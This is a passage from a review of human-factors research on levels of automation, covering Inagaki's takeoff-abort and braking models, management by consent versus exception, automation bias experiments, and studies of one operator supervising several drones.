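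The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, interpret it, decide, and start braking or carry on. In Inagaki's model, the alert can be false, the pilot can misread the situation, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms like those of engine failure. The pilot may also hesitate while judging whether the alert is true. Wrong and late decisions both have harmful consequences, which vary with the situation.

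Inagaki proved that, under these assumptions, neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority. The pilot should have it when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, the choice depends on the circumstances. A fixed intermediate level would assign authority wrongly either far below V1 or close to it.

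According to the model, the display has to change if the pilot is to keep authority throughout. An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, and pilots can misjudge which applies. Inagaki proposed also showing "Go" or "Abort", which would add decision automation, at about level 4, to a display that had offered only information. In experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass between person and computer.

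Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, extended the reasoning to cars. In one of their cases, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does not react. The computer can warn the driver or apply the brakes itself. Let $a$ be the probability that it recognises the danger, $b$ the probability that it recognises that the driver is not braking, and $r$ the probability that the driver responds effectively to a warning. The probabilities of preventing an accident are then:

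$$P_{\text{warning}} = a\,b\,r \qquad\qquad P_{\text{braking}} = a\,b$$

Automatic braking prevents at least as many accidents as a warning, because it does not depend on the driver's response. With invented values of 0.95 for $a$, 0.99 for $b$ and 0.7 for $r$, a warning prevents about 66% of the accidents and automatic braking about 94%. The second figure holds only if the brakes always prevent the accident once the computer has recognised the danger.

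The computer may also detect danger where there is none. This happens equally often under both designs, but the consequences differ. A needless warning can make the driver distrust the system, while needless emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose there is one false detection for every real emergency that the driver fails to notice. With the values above, automatic braking prevents 0.28 more accidents per emergency than a warning does. It is therefore better if the harm from an accident is more than about 3.5 times the extra harm from needless braking compared with a needless warning.

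Waiting for more data could reduce false detections, but it leaves the driver less time to respond to a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan also question whether it is wise to blame a person for an accident merely because they had authority, if they had almost no time to use it.

Drivers and pilots may still object to giving up control. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) regard automation that can take authority under time pressure as necessary for safety, but say it is not obvious that people will accept it.

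### Eight vehicles and one reviewer

A constructed example shows how consent and exception compare when there are simply too many decisions. One operator supervises four drones, each drone raises a decision every 40 seconds, and a proper review takes 8 seconds. The share of the operator's time that reviews take up is:

$$\frac{4 \times 8}{40} = 80\%$$

Requests bunch together, however, so a queue forms even at this load. Inagaki mentions a model by Walden and Rouse that treats a pilot as a single server with a queue of waiting tasks. A standard queueing formula applies the same idea to the drones. If requests arrive at random, the share of time in use is $\rho$ and each review takes $s$ seconds, then the average wait before a review begins is:

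$$\frac{\rho\,s}{2(1-\rho)} = \frac{0.8 \times 8}{2 \times 0.2} = 16 \text{ seconds}$$

A fifth drone would take the load to 100%, and the queue would tend to keep growing. With eight drones, the load is 160%. They raise 120 decisions in ten minutes, but the operator has time to review only 75. Under management by consent, the other 45 get no answer, so the drones don't act on them.

To compare the losses, suppose 5% of the proposals are bad, which is six bad proposals in ten minutes. A full review catches 90% of the bad ones, and the operator replaces those with something better at no further loss. Each unanswered request counts as a loss of 1 unit. Under management by exception, the operator reviews 75 proposals chosen at random and the machine carries out the rest.

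The operator could also keep up with all 120 requests by cutting each review to 5 seconds. The table shows the expected results for ten minutes, assuming that these hurried reviews catch only half of the bad proposals and that uneven arrivals cause no delay.

| Arrangement | Requests with no answer | Bad proposals carried out | Cost if each bad proposal costs 10 | Cost if each bad proposal costs 50 |
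|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent, full reviews | 45 | 0.4 | 49 | 64 |
| Consent, hurried reviews | 0 | 3.0 | 30 | 150 |
| Exception, full reviews | 0 | 2.6 | 26 | 131 |

As with the single drone near the missile site, the choice between consent with full reviews and exception depends on the error rate. At 5%, consent does less harm if a bad proposal is more than 20 times as harmful as an unanswered request. A heavier load makes the choice more important but doesn't change which option is better.

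Hurried consent does worse than management by exception in both columns. The operator has a say in every decision but reviews the proposals so poorly that more bad ones get through. This result depends on the invented catch rates, and it would reverse if hurried reviews caught more than about 56% of the bad proposals. It could also reverse if operators became careless under management by exception because they knew the machine would act anyway.

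Sorting the decisions by risk may be better than any of these arrangements. Suppose 72 of the 120 decisions are minor, such as small changes of speed, and the machine handles them alone. Reviewing the other 48 takes 384 seconds, or 64% of the ten minutes. The operator can then fully review every important decision under management by consent, even with eight drones.

### Four meanings of "intermediate"

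"Share the decisions" could describe several of these arrangements, and writers on the subject use "intermediate" in at least four ways.

| Meaning | Example in a drone control station |
|---|---|
| A middle level on the ten-level scale | The software recommends a route and the operator enters it |
| High automation of information with less of decisions | Software predicts every threat and the operator plans the routes |
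| Consent in place of exception | No drone changes course until the operator approves |
| Delegation of some tasks but not others | Software manages speed and fuel alone, and the operator decides where to search |

Cummings and colleagues use the first meaning and count levels 2 to 6 as intermediate, from a machine that only lists options to one that acts unless someone stops it. The 2007 recommendation for military command uses the second meaning. The fourth meaning resembles what Inagaki calls partitioning, in which a driver might steer while the computer controls the speed. Every task in such a system can be fully manual or fully automatic, with none at an intermediate level.

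The line between consent and exception is also in dispute. For Inagaki, the person keeps final authority only up to level 5. In discussing systems that adjust their own automation, however, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo say the operator keeps decision authority both when the system asks permission before adding automation and when it adds automation unless the operator objects. The level of a particular system can also be uncertain. Automatic ground-collision avoidance is at level 7 in the 2000 paper, but Inagaki puts it at level 6, presumably because the pilot gets a warning and a chance to act first.

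Some forms of shared control don't fit on the scale. Inagaki and Sheridan describe a car that detects a dangerous lane change and makes the steering wheel slightly stiffer. The driver can still change lanes by pushing harder, so the computer neither waits for approval nor sets a deadline for a veto.

These differences limit what any one experiment can show. If people recover better from a failure after working at level 4 than at level 10, that is evidence against fully automating the decision, but it gives no reason to prefer management by consent over management by exception, because the experiment included neither.

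## Laboratory experiments on levels, stages and automation failure

An experimenter can make automation fail by switching it off or by having it give wrong advice. Switching it off tests whether people can still take over, since they usually know that they have to. Wrong advice also tests whether they notice the error first. The early experiments on intermediate levels switched the automation off, while the comparisons of information automation with decision automation used wrong advice.

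### Taking over from automation that has stopped

In an early experiment, reported in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an expert system, which then failed. People took longer to make decisions after the failure, and this delay was associated with poorer situation awareness. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on the task to passively watching the software do it.

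Researchers often cite this experiment in favour of intermediate levels, but one of its results complicates their argument. According to Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, the group whose performance fell most on returning to manual work had used a "consensual" expert system, which resembled management by consent, where the aid acts once the person confirms its proposal. The experiment therefore supports keeping people involved in decisions, but suggests that asking for their approval may not be enough.

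Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, compared ten levels of automation. Thirty university students watched boxes of different colours and sizes move towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They received rewards for eliminating boxes and penalties for any that reached the centre. They could not eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy.

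Each trial lasted ten minutes. In two of the four trials, the automation handed control back to the student three times at random intervals, for one minute each. In the other two, the simulation froze three times while the student answered questions about the state of the task.

The ten levels differ from those of the 1978 scale. They divide four functions between person and computer: monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. The table leaves out monitoring, which the person did at level 1, the computer did at level 10, and both shared at every level between.

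| Level | Who generates options | Who selects | Who carries out the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
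| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3. Kaber and Endsley call these levels "low-intermediate", but the computer made no decisions at either and only helped carry out the student's choices, much as an autopilot flies waypoints that a drone operator has entered.

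Students dealt with fewer boxes when they and the computer both generated options. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that joint generation was significantly worse than generation by either the person or the computer alone. Considering the computer's options as well as one's own may take too long in fast work. The result counts against the idea that sharing a decision combines the strengths of both sides. However, the students let the fewest boxes reach the centre at levels 7 and 8, and at level 8 they and the computer both generated options.

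When control returned to the students, they recovered more slowly and dealt with fewer boxes if they had been working at level 3 or 8, both of which let them queue boxes in advance. Kaber and Endsley suggest that students were thinking about the boxes still to come and so paid too little attention to the current state of the task. Students recovered better from levels where they still helped carry out each choice. Those at level 3 had made every decision themselves, so being less involved in decisions cannot explain their poor recovery.

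The results for situation awareness are even harder to reconcile with the argument for intermediate levels. Students understood the task's priorities and progress better at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the computer made the selection or took part in it, than at any other level. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to students having more time to look at the boxes when they had less to do. When work comes too fast for anyone to finish, that extra time may help more than the knowledge people gain by making the selections themselves. The trials also lasted only ten minutes, which may be too short for an operator to lose track of the work.

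*The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* (Kaber and Endsley, 2004) reports a later experiment in which people had a second task to monitor and control alternated between manual and automated. Low-level automation produced the best performance on the main task. Intermediate levels improved situation awareness, but the better awareness did not improve performance or reduce workload. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, which apparently describes the same experiment, reports 30 participants and identifies the best level as batch processing, which again leaves every choice to the person. Better awareness could still help in an emergency, but planned switches between manual and automated control are a milder test than an unexpected failure.

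The robot-arm simulation by Kaber, Onal and Endsley supports intermediate levels more directly, because people coped better with a malfunction after working at those levels than after working at higher ones.

### Which skills fade

Manzey and colleagues compared three aids on a more complex task. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. The system ran by itself until a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor. An alarm then went off, and the student had to identify the cause and order the right repair. The repair took 60 seconds, during which the affected subsystem needed manual control. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

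The researchers divided the students into four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid throughout. The others had one of these:

- an aid that diagnosed the fault (information automation)
- an aid that also listed the actions to take (roughly level 4)
- an aid that also carried out those actions once the student confirmed the diagnosis and plan (management by consent)

The students trained on the first day and worked through five 40-minute blocks on the second, with six matched faults in each block. Everyone worked manually in the first and last blocks, and the three aided groups had their aids in the middle three.

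All three aids raised the share of correct diagnoses to about 100%, compared with 91% for the group without an aid. The consent group identified faults fastest, in 20.9 seconds on average, while the other two aided groups took 28.3 and 28.5 seconds. The aids all gave the same diagnosis, so the consent group was faster because it accepted the diagnosis sooner. It also kept the oxygen level in range for longer, as expected, since the aid did the stabilising.

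When the researchers removed the aids in the last block, students could still diagnose faults, a skill they had continued to practise. They were faster than in the first block, probably because of this practice. The groups that had stabilised the system themselves had also improved at stabilising it, but the consent group, for whom the aid had done this, had become slightly worse. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers pooled the other two aided groups, although they call the evidence weak. As with the boxes, the loss of skill came from automating actions.

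An earlier experiment on essentially the same task gave a different result. Manzey and colleagues report that Lorenz, Di Nocera, Roettger and Parasuraman (2002) compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. After the automation failed completely, people who had used the veto aid performed better. They had also spent more time checking its diagnoses.

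This may be because the veto period had a fixed length, so a quick answer did not speed up the repair. In the later experiment, the consent aid acted as soon as the student clicked, which rewarded a quick click. Differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make the result from Lorenz and colleagues hard to interpret. If the explanation is right, though, management by exception can encourage more checking than management by consent, provided the operator has nothing more urgent to do during the countdown. An operator supervising eight drones would probably spend the countdown on another drone.

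### When the advice is wrong

Crocoll and Coury's 1990 experiment used an air-defence task in which people identified targets and decided whether to engage them. Some people received information about a target's status, and others received a recommendation about its identity. When Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published their model in 2000, they knew of no other direct comparison of these two kinds of aid. According to *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, errors by the aid did more harm when it gave a recommendation.

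Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) extended this comparison with a more realistic battlefield simulation. Participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. The information aid listed possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units. Three decision aids went further:

- the low-level aid ranked all the pairings
- the medium-level aid showed the best three
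- the high-level aid showed only the best one

The aids correspond roughly to levels 2, 3 and 4 of the 1978 scale, so even the "high" aid is within the limit that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had set for risky decisions. The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time.

Correct advice from any of the aids made decisions more accurate. Decision aids helped more than the information aid, and the benefit grew from the low level to the high one. Reliable decision aids also made decisions significantly faster. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three decision aids but not with the information aid. The harm was greater when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60%.

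Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo interpret these results as supporting a moderate level of decision automation. But neither the medium nor the low level protected people from wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues add that accuracy fell most with the single recommendation, so offering several options may reduce the harm. Still, the clearest difference was between information automation and decision automation of any level, which counts against simply preferring the middle of the scale.

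Whether a decision aid is worth its errors depends on how often it is right. Suppose, with invented figures, that people choose correctly 80% of the time without an aid. With a decision aid, they choose correctly 95% of the time when it is right and 50% when it is wrong. With an information aid, the figures are 88% and 80%. If each aid is right with probability $r$, the overall percentages of correct choices are:

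$$\text{decision aid: } 95r + 50(1-r) \qquad \text{information aid: } 88r + 80(1-r)$$

| How often the aid is right | Correct choices with decision aid | Correct choices with information aid |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 85% |
| 80% | 86% | 86% |
| 95% | 93% | 88% |

At 60% reliability, the decision aid is worse than having no aid. The two aids break even at about 81%, and above that the decision aid is better. This assumes that people catch the same share of errors however reliable the aid is. The battlefield results suggest they catch a smaller share as it improves, which would raise the break-even point. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally harmful, and an attack on the wrong target may be much worse than a missed opportunity.

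Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo point out that people with an information aid still have to rate the options themselves. If rating the options is what protects them from wrong advice, information automation will be less safe when it leaves them little to judge.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), as described by Manzey and colleagues, tested two aids for pilots dealing with aircraft icing. One told pilots whether ice was forming on the wing or on the tailplane and left the response to them. The other also recommended a response. Pilots made considerably more correct responses with either aid than without one, as long as the aid was accurate. When either aid was inaccurate, they did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater with the aid that recommended a response.

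The results may differ from those of the battlefield task because of how much the operator still had to decide. Someone given a list of pairings and distances still has to weigh them up, but a pilot who believes that the ice is on the tailplane has much less left to decide, so a wrong diagnosis can lead almost directly to a wrong action. The 2000 model classes both the list and the diagnosis as information automation.

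### Looking without seeing

The space-capsule experiment also tests this point, because all three aids gave a diagnosis. Near the end of the aided blocks, after 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. The researchers had told the students that the aid was not perfectly reliable and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified this fault correctly. The aid's wrong diagnosis misled 6 of the 14 who received only a diagnosis, 7 of the 14 who also received advice and 5 of the 14 in the consent group. The differences between the three aids were not statistically significant, but with groups this small, the experiment would probably have missed even a real difference of 20 percentage points, so it doesn't prove that the level is irrelevant. The errors in the diagnosis-only group show that an aid can mislead many people without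 recommending any action.

The students had to click on a reading to see it, and it stayed visible for ten seconds, so the researchers could tell which readings each student had opened. While the aids were working correctly, students opened about 93.5% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis. The level of automation made a difference only for the most complex faults, where a full check also required the student to try control actions and watch their effect. The consent group tended to skip those actions.

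Incomplete checking explains fewer than half of the errors. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent their usual time. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed it had looked at the readings without taking them in.

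A second experiment tested this with 88 engineering students, all using the consent aid. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked each student what they had seen. Eleven students had followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had not checked all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed. Only one knew the data contradicted the aid and had followed it anyway.

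These results show a weakness in management by consent. A designer can require operators to approve each action, and even to open the relevant data first, but neither requirement ensures that they think about what they are approving. In Olson's work, pilots often failed to detect conflicts in the instructions they were reviewing, which suggests that professional experience does not remove the problem.

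Seeing the aid fail early was a better safeguard. Of the 44 students who met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, 2 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail. Whether the aid had given 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the final error made no significant difference. Students who had not seen an early failure opened 92.0% of the necessary readings, compared with 97.4% for those who had. These students kept checking the aid even as it went on working and their trust in it recovered somewhat.

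One early failure cut the error rate from about 20% to 5% without changing the level of automation. A designer who can't choose a safer level may still be able to help operators by exposing them to wrong advice in training. The sessions lasted only a few hours, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

### Leaving the weapon to the pilot

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, compared a form of automation that required the pilot's consent with full automation in a flight simulator. Twelve pilots, averaging 1,183 flying hours, had to follow a path in the sky, respond to abnormal lights and gauges, and attack targets on the ground. They always did the first two tasks by hand. With partial automation of targeting, the computer found and identified the target and selected a weapon, but the pilot decided whether to release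 it. With full automation, the computer also released the weapon.

The pilots followed the flight path most accurately under full automation, less accurately under partial automation and least accurately under manual control. They responded to the lights and gauges faster under partial automation, averaging 3.28 seconds, than under full automation, averaging 3.81 seconds. Neither time differed significantly from the time in the manual trials.

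Hancock concludes that the results support leaving weapon release to the pilot. The support is weak, because one task favoured partial automation and the other favoured full automation, and neither involved releasing a weapon. Pilots may also have responded more slowly under full automation because they had to watch the gauges while counting the targets the system correctly destroyed, a number they knew they would have to report.

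Each automated trial ended with the computer choosing the wrong weapon. Under full automation, pilots missed only one of these errors, but they could notice an error only after the weapon had been fired. The main argument for requiring the pilot's consent is that a pilot who sees the mistake can still refuse to fire. Measuring how quickly pilots respond to a gauge cannot capture that benefit.

Hancock had also expected full automation to be more stressful, because pilots would feel responsible for a weapon they did not control. Their ratings of workload and mood showed no such effect. The automated trials lasted only six minutes, which Hancock thinks may have been too short for differences in workload to develop. A target appeared about once a minute, far more often than in real operations, so the pilots had little chance to become bored or inattentive.

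### Rare failures in short sessions

Controlled experiments can show that an aid causes errors. In the capsule task, students with the same training faced the same fault and were randomly assigned to work with or without an aid. One of the 14 students without an aid got it wrong, compared with 18 of the 42 who had one. Accident investigators can rarely make such a comparison because they don't know what the same crew would have done without the automation.

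Manzey and colleagues cite two closely related experiments by Bahner and colleagues in which participants followed a wrong diagnosis, 21% in one and 75% in the other. Since the error rate varies this much between similar laboratory tasks, it is a poor guide to the rate in other settings, such as a control room.

Surprise is also difficult to study because each participant can be surprised only once. After one failure, people check more carefully, as the second capsule experiment showed, so their responses to later failures in the same session measure something different. The students with the moving boxes took over three times in each failure trial, and after the first time they presumably expected to have to do so again. If only the first failure counts, each participant provides a single observation. With 14 people in a group, an observed error rate of 43% has a margin of error of about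 26 percentage points. Reducing that to 10 points would require about 94 people for each aid.

Experimenters also need the automation to fail during the experiment. At the pace of the capsule task, with six faults in 40 minutes, an aid that gave one wrong diagnosis in 1,000 would take about 111 hours to produce an error. The researchers instead scheduled one after 18 correct diagnoses. The battlefield aids were wrong at least one time in five, which would be unacceptable in many real systems. People who use a much more reliable aid for years may check it far less than students do in an afternoon experiment.

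Manzey and colleagues note that their experiment may have underestimated the loss of manual skill, which usually develops over months or years. A student who learned to stabilise the capsule the day before has had little time to learn the skill or forget it. An experienced operator may start with a more durable skill, but then goes much longer without using it.

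## Experiments with one person supervising several vehicles

The argument for intermediate levels starts from operator overload. Simulations with several vehicles can show what happens when four aircraft need attention at once, which tests of an aid for a single task cannot. Their results are hard to compare because a level of automation can apply to very different parts of the operator's job.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, divide the job into three nested loops. The innermost loop is motion control, which keeps the vehicle stable. The middle loop is navigation, which covers routes, arrival times and avoiding threats. The outermost is mission management, which includes deciding what to photograph or attack. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too, so an operator who has to fly a drone by hand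 has little attention left for its mission.

### Consent and exception with up to four aircraft

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception in a simulated search for targets. One person controlled up to four aircraft, and the researchers also varied the quality of the decision aid. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports that management by consent had clear performance advantages over the other two. According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, it also produced the best ratings of situation awareness and the most trust.

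This experiment gives the most direct support for the argument because it included both neighbouring levels and varied the number of vehicles. People performed worse with a less reliable aid, partly because they trusted it less, and trust fell further as the number of aircraft rose. Trust was higher when people took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions.

Ruff and others published a follow-up in 2004, but later accounts of it conflict. Cummings and Mitchell write in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that the advantage of consent over exception disappeared in the second study. The 2007 review, which they co-wrote with others, cites both studies as evidence that consent was superior. Only one experiment therefore clearly supports the advantage over exception.

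Cummings and Mitchell also object that the two studies assigned a single level of automation to the whole job. If consent helped, a designer would not know whether it helped with navigation, the mission or both.

### Four aircraft and a strike schedule

To avoid that problem, Cummings and Mitchell kept motion control and navigation the same for everyone and varied only the support for mission management. Their 12 participants included students, trainee officers and serving military personnel. Each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air-defence sites, with a fixed time window for each strike.

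After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person completed two half-hour sessions. One contained 7 unexpected events, such as a new threat or a system failure, and the other contained 13, some of them less than a minute apart. Three people used each of these displays:

| Support | Approximate level | What the operator had |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | A text table of arrival times, deadlines and next actions |
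| Passive | 2 | The same information as a coloured timeline |
| Active | 4 | The timeline, a forecast of busy periods and a suggestion for relieving each one |
| Super-active | 6 | The timeline, with the computer arming and firing weapons unless the operator vetoed it |

In the quieter session, the type of support made no significant difference to performance. Performance fell in the busy session, and the three people with active support scored significantly lower than those in the other three groups, which did not differ significantly from one another. So an intermediate level did worst under heavy workload, where it should be most useful according to the case for intermediate levels.

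Cummings and Mitchell trace the problem to a button for postponing a strike. Operators could use it to ask an outside authority for a delay. The authority was almost certain to grant a request made 15 minutes ahead and certain to refuse one made when the deadline was imminent. The active display highlighted future periods when several aircraft would need the operator at once. It highlighted them all in the same way, although those forecast for the next 5 minutes were very likely to happen and those 10 to 15 minutes away were much less likely.

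Operators allowed for this difference when they had time. Under pressure, they treated every forecast clash as equally likely and kept trying to perfect the whole schedule, to the detriment of their immediate task. They averaged 27 requests for delay in the busy session, while operators with the text table averaged 5. The suggestions made this worse because each one dealt with a single clash and could create another later.

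The forecast is information automation and the suggestion is decision automation, so the experiment cannot show which of them caused the harm. If it was mainly the forecast, as the researchers' explanation implies, the result is a reason not to automate information freely. Even a correct prediction can draw attention to the wrong problem if the display doesn't show how uncertain the prediction is.

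The experiment also does not cleanly compare management by consent with management by exception, because the two displays helped operators with different decisions. The active display suggested changes to the schedule and left arming and firing to the operator. The super-active display automated the firing and made no suggestions about the schedule. With only three people in each group, one weak operator could also have lowered a group's average considerably.

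The busy session also showed two ways of coping with overload. One operator concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to attend to all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six. These are only two people, but the first operator had in effect reduced the number of vehicles without changing the level of automation.

### Attacks on cancelled targets

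During the sessions, a text message sometimes cancelled a target, and the operator had to stop the attack. Participants wrongly destroyed seven targets in the busy session and one in the quiet session, a significant difference. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a longer report on the experiment, states that management by exception performed best on several measures but led to more attacks on friendly targets.

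Cummings and Mitchell interpret these attacks as automation bias, meaning that operators let the computer fire without checking the updated orders. The evidence for this is weak. The difference between levels was not statistically significant, and the group with the text table also destroyed more wrong targets than the two middle groups. That group fired every weapon by hand, so reliance on automatic firing cannot explain its errors.

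Operators under management by exception also tended to understand the current situation best, though the difference was not statistically significant. They had fewer actions to perform and more time to watch, like the students in the moving-boxes experiment when the computer made the selections. The extra time did not help them predict what would happen next.

Cummings and Mitchell conclude that management by exception may be unsuitable for releasing weapons but appropriate for reconnaissance. That is reasonable advice even if the bias was no worse at this level, given the harm a wrong attack would do.

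Requiring operators' consent did not prevent the same bias in a project by Dunlap, which Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe. Operators supervised four, six or eight combat drones and could accept a proposed plan, reject it or submit another. In one experiment they began accepting the proposals automatically because these were usually right, and attacks on non-targets increased at higher levels of automation. Dunlap's final design limited each operator to four drones.

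### When checking takes longer than planning

More automation can slow down routine work even when nobody makes a serious mistake. Calhoun, Draper and Ruff (2009) had people plan routes at three levels of automation while supervising either one vehicle or three. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) reports that people took longer to finish the routing task when automation was high. The aid was imperfect, so they spent the extra time checking its routes.

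A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that planning a route by hand takes $m$ seconds, checking a proposed route takes $c$ seconds, and a proportion $q$ of proposals are bad, so that the operator has to plan those routes by hand after all. The average time per route with the aid is:

$$c + q\,m$$

The aid saves time only if this is less than $m$, that is, if $c < (1-q)\,m$. The table uses invented figures: manual planning takes 30 seconds, one proposal in five is bad, and each vehicle needs a new route every two minutes.

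| Arrangement | Average time per route | Most vehicles one person could serve |
|---|---|---|
| Planning by hand | 30 seconds | 4 |
| Aid whose routes take 25 seconds to check | 31 seconds | 3 |
| Aid whose routes take 10 seconds to check | 16 seconds | 7 |

The limits are optimistic because they ignore queues, but they still show why a level can suit one control station and not another. An operator with two vehicles has time to plan by hand, while an operator with six needs an aid, and only the aid whose routes can be checked quickly helps. If a display cannot shorten the checking time, the operator must either supervise fewer vehicles or let some routes go ahead unchecked.

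Ruff and Calhoun similarly conclude that operators of a highly automated system need an efficient way to interact with the automation and see the reasons for its choices. But slower work is not necessarily worse. The people who spent longer on the routes were doing the checking that management by consent depends on, and a measure of speed does not count any errors they caught.

Two further experiments in the same programme tested the effect of giving related tasks different levels of automation. Operators assigned new imaging tasks to aircraft and then replanned the routes, with low or high automation of each step. They completed both steps faster when the levels matched. The operators had reported a fairly low workload, so the researchers repeated the experiment with more frequent and more difficult tasks. Operators again performed better on several tasks when the levels matched.

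Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to operators losing track of which steps the automation was handling. Their result complicates the procedure in the 2000 model, in which the designer chooses a level for each function separately. If the levels that are ideal for assignment and routing differ, using both may produce a worse system than using the same level for both functions.

A study of camera views in the same programme gives some support to an intermediate level. When operators moved from one drone to another, the picture either switched at once or "flew" out to a high view and down to the second drone. In the fully automatic version of the flying transition, the high view lasted two seconds. In the semi-automatic version, operators could look around and choose when to descend. The flying transition helped them decide where to point the new camera, and the results favoured letting them control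 the high view. Ruff and Calhoun caution that a longer automatic view might work as well, so the benefit of the semi-automatic version may have come from the extra time.

### How often a planner should ask

An automated planner can produce a new schedule every few seconds, far faster than an operator can review one. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, had a planner prompt operators to review schedules every 30, 45 or 120 seconds in a simulated mission with a mixed team of vehicles. More frequent replanning raised operators' workload and reduced overall system performance.

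The level of automation stayed the same throughout. At each review, the operator compared the new plan with the current one and could accept it, reject it or try to modify it. Until the operator approved a new plan, the vehicles followed the last approved one and could swap tasks among themselves. An unanswered prompt therefore did less harm than an unanswered request in the review-load calculation, where the drone did not act at all. Requiring the operator's consent is easier to sustain when the vehicles can keep working usefully while a request is pending.

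Some operators ignored the prompts, and about 35% were frustrated with the planner. Those who worked with it performed better and had a lower workload. This doesn't prove that cooperation caused these results, since more capable operators may have found it easier to cooperate. People with video game experience, for example, tended to work with the planner more.

Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, then gave 29 people a dial to change the interval between prompts themselves. Each person completed three 15-minute missions, which started with prompts every 30, 45 and 120 seconds respectively. They could choose any interval from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off.

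Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions, but the starting value influenced their choices. The median of their average settings was 30 seconds in missions that started at 30, 45 seconds in those that started at 45, and about 93 seconds in those that started at 120. Workload did not differ between the three conditions, unlike in the experiment with fixed intervals.

The starting interval still affected mission results. Operators found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when they started at 30 seconds, and destroyed the most hostile targets when they started at 45. The reason is unclear, since they opened the planning screen about equally often in all three conditions and their average dial settings did not correlate with any measure of performance. Frequent prompts may have distracted them even when they did not respond.

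There may also be no single best rate. Maere and Clare (2010), in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that more replanning led to more targets destroyed but poorer tracking. A designer has to know which matters more before choosing how often to interrupt the operator.

*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, reports that people guiding the planning software raised performance by up to 50%, but did not significantly improve performance on tasks that needed fast, precise calculation. Operators decided where to search and which tasks belonged in the plan, and the software decided which vehicle did each task and calculated its path. This is intermediate automation in the sense that operators delegated some tasks and kept others, including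 approving every weapon launch.

Operators can also guide the planner by changing its goals. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues let people choose which goals the software should weigh when comparing plans for four vehicles. When operators could select several goals at once, they had better situation awareness and more spare attention, and they rated their own performance highest, but mission performance did not improve significantly.

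### How many vehicles one person can handle

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues collected estimates of the largest number of vehicles one operator could control effectively. The table converts their categories back to the ten-level scale. Every system automated motion control.

| Study | Level for navigation | Level for mission management | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, no further aid | 1 | 1 | 1 |
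| Dixon and colleagues, autopilot | 4–5 | 1 | 2 |
| Dixon and colleagues, automatic alerts | 1 | 4–5 | 2 |
| Ruff and colleagues | 4–6 | 4–5 | 4 |
| Dunlap | 4–5 | 4–5 | 4 |
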